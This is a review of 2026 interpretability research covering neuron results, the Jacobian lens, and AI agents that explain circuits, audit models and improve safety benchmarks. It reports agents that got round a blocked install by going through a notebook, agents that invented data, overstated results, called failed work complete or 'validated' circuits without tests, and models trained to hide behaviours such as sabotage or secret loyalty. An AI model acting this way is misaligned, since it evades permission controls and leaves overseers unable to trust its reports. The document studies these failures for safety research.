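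*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Neurons therefore have the same weakness as autoencoders when labelled examples are available, but they require no extra training.

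Small groups of neurons can sometimes account for a behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search over ten million prompts for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that tend to influence the same predictions. One group of six makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the effect of removing neurons by the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. Removing the six gave a median of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are always active, while removing the rest of the neurons in those six layers, gave 0.053. If the original model had been certain of the next word, and the divergence was calculated with natural logarithms, the altered models would give that word probabilities of 0.7% and 95%.

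### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire's 2.9% figure comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous group, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In every family of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number they needed went up:

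| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so even a much smaller share of them is a larger number. Reading a label for each of the 286,000 neurons behind a single prediction would take 79 hours at one second per label. The six neurons for "an" and the roughly 100 for subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* are few enough to read because they explain only one aspect of the prediction, while most of the model keeps running as usual. Neurons may therefore be convenient for teams with narrow questions, but a complete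 explanation gets longer as models grow.

The group also found that Goodfire's rule leaves out the "shared expert", a set of neurons that processes every token. When these neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, although 12% would be enough if researchers ranked all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same expert. The group hasn't yet tested this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself. None of these results directly contradicts the 90% figure, because the group hasn't yet checked what the neurons do.

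testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so a description that works on ordinary text may fail where it matters. The pseudonymous writer suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, odd tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

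Other researchers had objected to the essay in October, before the November papers came out. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the researchers behind AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind AlgZoo, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. The November results weaken Potts's objection because they include measurements that others can repeat, but they do much less to answer Hilton's.

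### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with one main function, while Hilton's 0.01% is a judgement about how much of a model's computation anyone can explain. Someone might know which neurons detect Dallas and Texas without knowing whether the model first identifies Texas and then works out "Austin", or has memorised the answer.

Suppose a model has 40 layers of 25,000 neurons each, and researchers have correctly labelled 90% of its million neurons. Each layer has 625 million possible connections to the next, or about 24 billion in total. If researchers had worked out what a million of these connections do, they would understand about 0.004% of them. Many connections are probably unimportant, so this percentage may understate how well researchers understand the model, but labelling the last 10% of neurons would barely change the percentage.

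The dispute affects where a team should spend its money. If neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes, a team can skip training an autoencoder and experiment on the model directly, which saves compute and removes the question of whether the reconstruction is accurate. The team then needs more experiments on how neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

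### Self-repair, long reasoning and many steps

Some behaviours would be hard to explain even with perfect labels. One reason is self-repair, as when the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over from a disabled one. As an illustration, suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the correct name. When researchers disable it, backup heads add 1.5 that they didn't add before:

$$\text{measured drop} = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$$

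The head now seems only a quarter as important as it was. Researchers can prevent the repair by holding the later parts at their original activations, which gives a drop of 2. But this also blocks any influence the head normally has through those parts.

Extra compute doesn't solve this, because repeating the experiment on a million prompts only gives a precise average of the wrong quantity. Testing parts together can help, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer with 64 heads has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong.

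Long reasoning causes a different problem because an attribution graph explains one token, while a model may write thousands before it answers. The model also chooses most tokens partly at random, and each choice becomes input for the next. A complete explanation would have to cover the computation behind every token and how the earlier text influenced it. Researchers can narrow the search by letting the model continue many times from different points. If the model cheated in 20 of 100 continuations that started just before a sentence and in 70 of 100 that started just after it, that sentence would be a good place to look. But the experiment wouldn't show why the model wrote the sentence.

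An agent's behaviour can extend over many steps. For example, a model might read a file at step 3, form a plan, and delete somebody's data at step 60. A graph of the final command may show only that the model was following its own notes. To find the cause, researchers have to connect activations across dozens of calls to other programs, which run outside the network. They can produce more graphs, but they still need a way to decide which ones belong together.

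### The Jacobian lens

New tools may help with some of this. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates an activation in the middle of a model into words, so researchers can see concepts the model is using but hasn't written down. The researchers used it to find that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, control and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing.

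A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in a later activation changes when each number in an earlier one goes up slightly. Those rates differ from one text to another, so the J-lens averages them over many token positions. In simplified form,

$$\bar{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

where $J_i$ is the table for position $i$. Multiplying an activation by $\bar{J}$ estimates its typical effect near the output, where the model's own weights can convert it into words. A feature for Texas might come out as "Texas" several layers before the model writes "Austin".

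The original lens is weak because it counts every position equally, including some with very noisy rates. For example, if 99 positions have a rate of 1 and one has a rate of 200, the average is almost 3, which matches none of them. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The new lens also computes the rates more faithfully, using a method from an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filters out spurious words.

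In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still a single table for each layer, so anyone using the J-lens can switch to it without changing anything else. The improvement came mainly from averaging more carefully, which suggests that the original lens was limited more by its method than by a lack of data. Anthropic has released the code and an interactive demonstration, so outsiders can run the remaining tests, such as checking whether the lens finds steps that a simple probe or a direct question to the model would miss.

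Those tests also matter for the neuron results, because Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what each neuron adds. If the lens translates an activation wrongly, it can make a neuron look tidier or messier than it is. The lens also leaves researchers with a lot to read. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens with a 60-layer model produces 600,000 activations, and the lens gives a separate list of words for each one.

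## Giving interpretability work to AI agents

A research agent could read 600,000 lists of words, which no person is going to do. Interpretability suits these agents better than most sciences do because every experiment runs in software. An agent can test a causal claim by loading a model, changing an activation and seeing the effect within seconds. A team can also restart an agent from the same point as often as it likes. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can search a model for a particular hidden goal only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

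Agents can also draw on some knowledge of nearly every field. Goodfire gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, which behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in these sequences, but a language model will recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark where the instructions for a protein end.

Interpretability research is difficult to give to agents because they have no simple way to check whether they are right. A programming agent can run tests and keep editing until they pass, but a research agent has no such tests for its explanation, or for whether it should give up and report that it found nothing. Goodfire adds that models have had far less training data on good experiments than on good software.

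### An agent's loop, step by step

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent that explains a circuit once somebody has located it. One of its test cases is a two-layer network that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that were "x" at each position in a sequence. For the input "c, x, a" it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The agent receives a few such examples and a list of the circuit's parts, but no description of what the parts do.

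HyVE studies one part of the model at a time. For the first MLP layer, it wrote a plan stating which activations it would record and what pattern it expected, then wrote and ran Python code and summarised the result. The size of the layer's output differed between "x" and other tokens, so the agent hypothesised that the layer marks whether each token is an "x".

Next, the agent plans an intervention that swaps the layer's activations between "x" tokens and other tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the output should change as if the tokens themselves had changed. For example, if "c" receives the activation of an "x", the output should go from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 1, 1, 2/3. If the output doesn't change this way, the agent sees the failed hypothesis and proposes another. It can try up to three hypotheses for each part, and it gets five attempts at each stage to write code that runs. After working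 through all the parts, it labels each one and describes what the whole circuit computes.

### Notebooks, supervision and memory

Goodfire's main lesson from its own agent, Scribe, was to let it work in a Jupyter notebook, a document in which code runs piece by piece while the model and data stay in memory. Most coding agents write a script and run all of it, so after a trivial mistake near the end they have to load everything again. If a model takes five minutes to load and the agent makes ten small mistakes, a notebook saves 50 minutes. A notebook also keeps the code, figures and comments for one experiment in one file, which makes the work easier for a person to check. Agents that use scripts tend to leave behind many near-duplicate files with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py".

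The notebook also creates a security problem. Goodfire has seen agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked by a permission setting, and then install it through the notebook. A team therefore needs to isolate the notebook itself.

Scribe began as an assistant that a researcher could talk to between steps. Goodfire later built an unsupervised version to start many experiments at once. Supervision lets a researcher catch mistakes early but takes up their time. A sensible compromise is to supervise the first experiment and, if it works, let agents run the follow-ups in parallel. Goodfire finds that models propose surprisingly good follow-ups once they have a first result.

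Several research agents can usefully work on the same question, unlike programming agents, which get in each other's way when they work on the same feature. Research agents tend to take different approaches, and if they reach the same conclusion independently, that counts as replication. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they have been reading each other's notes. Anthropic has found that teams of agents with a common goal can produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

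Passing on a project's history is harder. Much of what a researcher knows is in old chat threads or in the memory of ideas that didn't work, and Goodfire doubts that any instruction file can replace it. Newer systems make agents write more down. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each agent starts with a clean context and hands its plans and results to the next one as files. A separate file carries established findings, open questions and untried directions from one project to another. This lets an interrupted project resume, but agents still have no access to anything that nobody wrote down.

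### Searching for features

In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe the Evo 2 model, a sparse autoencoder for it and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features related to known biology. The agent found, among others, a feature that is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in the paper that introduced Evo 2, so the agent had followed a very loose instruction and found something that experts thought worth publishing. But this was a single run, so it doesn't show how often an agent would fail.

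*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) tested this systematically. It used 20 concepts, including Portuguese, cats, tax filing and reports of clinical symptoms. For each one, an agent had to find the best feature among the 131,072 in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT, the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. The agent wrote its own test texts and used a tool to see which features were most active on them or how active a particular feature was. For Portuguese, a good agent would try a Portuguese sentence, its Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal, and look for a feature active only on the first.

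The researchers then compared the agent's choice with a reference feature chosen by experts, using texts that the agent hadn't seen. They calculated three scores:

$$\text{rank} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\,r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

$$\text{selectivity} = 100 \cdot \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

$$\text{steering} = 100 \cdot \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_{\text{steered}} - T_{\text{control}}}{4}\right)$$

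Here $r$ is a feature's average position when all 131,072 features are ranked by how active they are on texts about the concept. A rank score of 100 means a tie with the expert. $A$ is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. Selectivity is 0 when $A$ is 0.5, as it would be by chance, and 100 when $A$ is 1. $T$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in Gemma's answers. The control is either unsteered Gemma or Gemma steered in a random direction, whichever rates higher. If steered answers average 2.5 and the control averages 0.5, the steering score is 50. The overall score is the average of the three scores.

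| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
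| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three are less than a point apart, and Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 each varied by about two points between runs, so their order means little. All ten agents came fairly close to the expert on selectivity, but the best reached only a little over half the expert's steering score.

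Agents that searched more did not reliably do better. Kimi K3 wrote about 39 texts per concept, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. It mattered more whether the agent wrote a revealing test and read the result correctly. Opus 5 found a candidate feature for "cat" with an activation of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, concluded that the feature was detecting the letters, and rejected it. For Portuguese, Opus 5 also wrote good tests but submitted a feature that was more active on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

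The overall score can also undervalue a useful feature. The feature Sol chose for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, 88.8 to 85.0. Its rank score was only 3.97 because its average place in the ordering was about 49 times further down than the expert's, but that wouldn't matter to someone who wanted Gemma to answer in Portuguese.

### Why features that steer are harder to find

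The gap is partly due to the test's design. The agents' tool returned only activations, so they had to submit a feature without first trying to steer with it. Some of the expert's features, by contrast, came from a public collection of features already known to work for steering. Agents might do much better if they could test their candidates, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much.

The other reason is that a feature can respond to a concept without doing much to produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which reflect what the model has read, from output features, which affect what it writes. They describe a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". When they turned it up moderately, the model didn't write about that concept. When they turned it up a lot, the model wrote "school school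 school", as if it had just read the word "primary". When they turned up a feature for "hair" in layer 22, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Few features work well as both input and output features. Arad and colleagues found mostly input features in the first half of the network and output features mainly in the last third. SAEScientist-Bench uses layers 9 and 20 of a 42-layer model, both in the first half, which probably made steering harder for everyone. Steering was still possible, as the expert's Portuguese feature in layer 9 shows.

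Arad and colleagues also offer a test that takes only one forward pass. They boost a feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the words associated with that feature become. Discarding the features that failed this test at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 on AxBench, the steering benchmark on which autoencoders had done badly. That is close to the 0.602 for LoRA finetuning but well below the 1.075 for prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. A team that wants agents to find steering features should therefore give them a tool for testing effects, which may well help more than a better model would.

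### Explaining features and circuits

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando combine two loops. In the first, an agent looks for features that are more active on one group of prompts than on others, such as Spanish prompts versus prompts in other languages. It corrects for the number of features it has tested, drops those with differences too small to matter, and passes on a shortlist. In the second, another agent proposes several explanations for a feature. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores the explanation in seven ways, and revises the explanation where it scored worst.

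One feature was originally labeled as expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. While revising the label, the agent noticed that the feature responds to informal French. For another feature, the explanations never converged. Code and medical research both scored well, and the agent reported both. In one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, the first loop also recovered neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand.

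The main result is that a revised explanation scored highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence for revision than it looks, because each feature had one original explanation and four revised ones. If all five were equally good and the scores were pure noise, a revised one would still score highest 80% of the time. With GPT-4o mini, the original scored highest 37% of the time, more often than the 20% expected from chance. The French example shows that revision can correct a bad label, but these percentages don't establish that it usually improves labels. A fairer comparison would let the system choose its best revision first and then test it against the original on new prompts.

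Software can already find the important connections in a circuit, and *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to do this by trial and error. The agent, which is not a language model, learns to remove connections from a network. After training on twelve behaviours, it can find circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search each time.

Khan and colleagues tested the next stage, explaining what the parts do. Their 84 circuits come from small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so there is ground truth for all 163 parts. They ran HyVE with four language models:

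| Model | Role labels correct | Description quality (0 to 1) | Circuit's task identified | Code ran without error | Quality of test plans (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

Assigning role labels is the easiest of these tests, because there are only five labels and an agent that always guessed the most common one would be right 44% of the time. Describing exactly what a part does was much harder.

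The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, averaging 1.94 out of 2 in a smaller sample rated by people. They had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code crashed about half the time, often because of errors in array shapes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code for weaker tests. Newer models and better software libraries should fix many of the crashes, but a test that can't refute the hypothesis is harder to spot because it can run without errors.

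An agent that chooses its own steps may also skip the test altogether. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with no prescribed steps. It identified as many of the tasks as HyVE did with the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. It would look just as good as an agent that had done the experiments if both were scored only on their answers.

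The researchers also tested HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it explained eight of the ten parts correctly and two partly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at identifying tasks in the small networks, it explained only one correctly, mostly because it treated signs of the answer inside a part as proof that the part helped produce the answer. Ten parts are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that an agent that does well on small artificial circuits may not do well on real ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent looked competitive with human experts on six published circuits, but an agent may remember the published answers to such circuits.

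### Auditing models for hidden behaviour

An auditor starts with less information than either of these systems, because nobody has given it a concept or a circuit. In July 2025 Anthropic described three agents for this work. The first investigates a model freely, using conversation, the model's training data and interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on a model with a hidden goal that human teams had earlier tried to find. The agent found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

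The gain from running more copies of an agent depends on recognising the right answer. If ten copies worked independently and each succeeded 13% of the time, at least one would find the goal in $1 - 0.87^{10} = 75\%$ of attempts. But the others would report wrong answers, some of them persuasive, and a person or another system would have to pick out the right one.

The second agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted, though a person then had to read through the many conversations it flagged. The 13% and 42% figures may be somewhat too high, since Anthropic also used the hidden-goal model while developing the investigator.

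A larger test followed in March 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to confess to it. They ran an agent with 13 different sets of tools, 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 audits, too many for a team of people to run. The agent could submit up to ten guesses per audit, and with conversation alone it found the behaviour about 37% of the time.

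Interpretability tools were key to finding the hidden goal in the 2025 study. Across the 56 models, they helped in some cases but were not the best tools. The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the answers. This raised the success rate above 50%. Autoencoder features helped with some models trained to oppose AI regulation. The agent found that features for AI governance and safety policy were active on unrelated prompts, guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation, and confirmed this by questioning the model.

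Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and found that its output often contained the clue, yet the agent still failed. Agents would use a good tool five or ten times and then return to ordinary conversation, or they would follow a misleading result, or see the behaviour they were looking for without recognising it. The best interpretability tool in this study was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports research in which such oracles gave agents no clear gains. Improving the tools won't help much while agents make poor use of what the tools already reveal.

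Agents may do better alongside a person. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment.

### When a benchmark decides what counts as success

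Agents do best when they can measure their own progress. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Claude worked overnight on an autoencoder benchmark that uses synthetic data and raised the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, from 0.88 to 0.95. A day later, with occasional human suggestions, it reached 0.97, as good as a probe trained on labelled examples. Part of the gain came from an algorithm in a 2010 paper that the researcher running the project had never heard of. The improvement may be specific to that synthetic data, so the next step would be to try autoencoders for real language models.

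Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale in 2026. Their agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. This is mostly not interpretability, but it shows how agents perform when a benchmark replaces a person's judgement of each result. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and measured each with three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

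$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that gets 0.6 on two benchmarks and 0 on the third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.4, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

Five agents work on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent reads a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard, then describes a method in a short paper before seeing any results. It trains the model for about half an hour on one GPU, posts its score to a shared forum, and starts a fresh session with a file recording what it has tried. When the researchers removed the forum in a single run, the final score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, so sharing notes may help when agents can check their results against a score.

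In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents' best methods improved on the original models for all ten failures, as measured on benchmarks the agents never saw. These methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to perfect safety. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to propose methods. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

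Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair contest. The people submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50 and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 5, the highest measured score would be about 63. The separate benchmarks show that the improvement is real, but the margin over people is uncertain.

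The difference in cost is easier to establish. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding GPUs, which is the price of 6.4 hours of one researcher's time. At that price, a team can afford many failures if people don't have to read them all.

Anything the benchmarks don't reliably measure may get worse. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Yet the winning method for each failure still reduced the model's ability to follow instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. These methods passed because the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat, but none of them won.

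Gains on a benchmark can also disappear outside it. In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine of them outperformed people, but that the gains disappeared in production. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 itself. It brought the model's score in a simulated audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%, although it was optimizing for that same audit.

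### Which stages agents do well

AI agents have done much better at some stages of interpretability projects than at others. The order below is a judgement, because the studies used different models and scales.

| Stage | How well agents do it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score on a fixed benchmark | Very well | Chen and colleagues |
| Proposing a hypothesis that fits the data | Well | Khan and colleagues |
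| Finding a feature that responds to a given concept | Nearly as well as experts | Tan and colleagues |
| Writing and running experiment code | Well with some models, badly with others | Khan and colleagues |
| Designing a test that could refute the hypothesis | Unevenly, and they may skip it | Khan and colleagues |
| Finding a feature that changes behaviour | About half the expert's score, without a chance to test it | Tan and colleagues |
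| Finding a hidden behaviour without a hint | Around a third to a half of the time | Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Choosing a question and deciding when to stop | Largely untested | Goodfire's experience |

Mechanist attempts nearly all of these stages in one system. It draws on a database of 13,000 interpretability studies and a library of 32 methods, and separate agents propose, run, check and revise experiments. Wang, Fang and colleagues gave it claims from 16 published papers, without the papers or their code, and asked it to test them. Human experts scored it 92.2% for carrying out experiments and 83.3% for designing them, about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code. Its score was lower on safety topics, at 67.4%.

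Mechanist also produced findings of its own. Language models sometimes confuse what is true with what somebody in the text believes, and Mechanist traced Pythia-1B's ability to report another person's belief largely to one attention head. Setting that head to zero reduced accuracy from 86% to 34% but barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text, and removing random heads made little difference. Claude Code often left out controlled interventions like this.

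People still chose the topic, and Wang, Fang and colleagues recommend that people keep setting the goals and the criteria for success, even though the system can run alone. Some evidence suggests that people needn't do much more than that when the criteria are good. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and 30 from ideas the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had picked the ten failures and checked the benchmarks by hand before any agent started work. Most questions about what happens inside a network don't have an equivalent benchmark yet.

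## Checking what the agents report

Without a benchmark, somebody has to read an agent's result and decide whether to believe it, which can take longer than the experiment did. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each of 30 interpretability projects. Chen and colleagues set five agents to work on a single alignment failure, and the agents tried roughly 150 methods in two days. If no benchmark had scored those methods, one person reviewing them at 2.2 hours each would have needed more than eight 40-hour weeks.

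Researchers in other fields have the same backlog. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a topic in optimisation theory or physical science and told them to keep making progress. Within a day, the agents in one run had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week, and a full review of all the runs would take them months. They have found no major scientific error so far, but a computer could check some of the results as formal proofs. Interpretability researchers rarely have that option, because a claim such as "this attention head copies names" is about how one particular network behaves, and someone has to test it by experiment.

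### How agents mislead

Goodfire's researchers found that their agents were biased towards optimism. Some took shortcuts, such as inventing data when they couldn't download a dataset and then plotting the trend they expected to find. Others presented weak results as strong ones, by calling an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal" or by highlighting the one input in a hundred that had worked. Goodfire compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers report only the analyses that came out well. In a third pattern, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing, an agent reports a breakthrough when a bug produces 100% accuracy.

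Invented data are the hardest of these to spot in a written report, because the agent makes them look like a real result. A reader can recognize a weak result if the report includes all the numbers, and perfect accuracy is a reason for suspicion.

Coding agents have often fabricated results or reported failed work as complete. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, MLR-Bench, on which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test of 97 scientific workflows in which three quarters of the failed runs in Claude Code still ended with a message that the work was complete. Newer models may well do better, and Goodfire expects many of the problems to fade.

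Agents have also misreported interpretability results. One agent that Bai and colleagues checked, which was studying the task with Mary and John, concluded that its results strongly supported its hypothesis. But its circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, which means that on average it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Chenhao Tan describes an agent that "validated" a circuit without running the model. Its code only checked whether each part of the circuit was on the list of parts the agent had started with.

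Goodfire distinguishes deep validation debt from shallow. Agents create deep debt when they write a large program that nobody understands, because people then can't change it without the agents' help. Unreviewed experiments create shallow debt, because researchers can carry on with related questions in the meantime.

That is true only while nobody builds on the unreviewed results. Mechanist, for example, passes a file of established findings from one project to the next. If a new project relies on five findings that are each 90% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

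### Comparing agents with published explanations

One way to check an agent is to give it a circuit that experts have already explained and see whether it reaches the same answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports such a test of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers used six published analyses, including the Mary and John circuits in two models, the circuit for predicting a later year, and one that tracks which box holds which object. The agent received the list of parts and had to work out what each one does. It looked at what the attention heads attended to, patched activations and translated them into words, averaging 4.5 rounds of experiments per part. Claude then grouped the parts by function, and GPT-5 judged the explanations by matching each to one of the experts' descriptions.

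The agent's explanations often matched the experts', though seldom completely. A much simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and prompted it for an explanation in a single pass, did about as well. The agent had done more careful work, such as testing whether an attention head that responded to people's names also responded to companies, but only its final explanation was scored.

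Some of the reference answers were also doubtful. Experts had labelled one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When the researchers ran the model on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When asked about the Mary and John circuit without being given any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles. During the analysis, it hadn't mentioned recognising the task and had mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, so its reports gave little sign that it had memorised the circuit. GPT-5, the judge, had memorised the circuit too.

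To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

The agent's accuracy fell substantially once the noise level $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence. At lower noise levels it lost little accuracy, either because it had memorized the answer or because it could still detect the real pattern.

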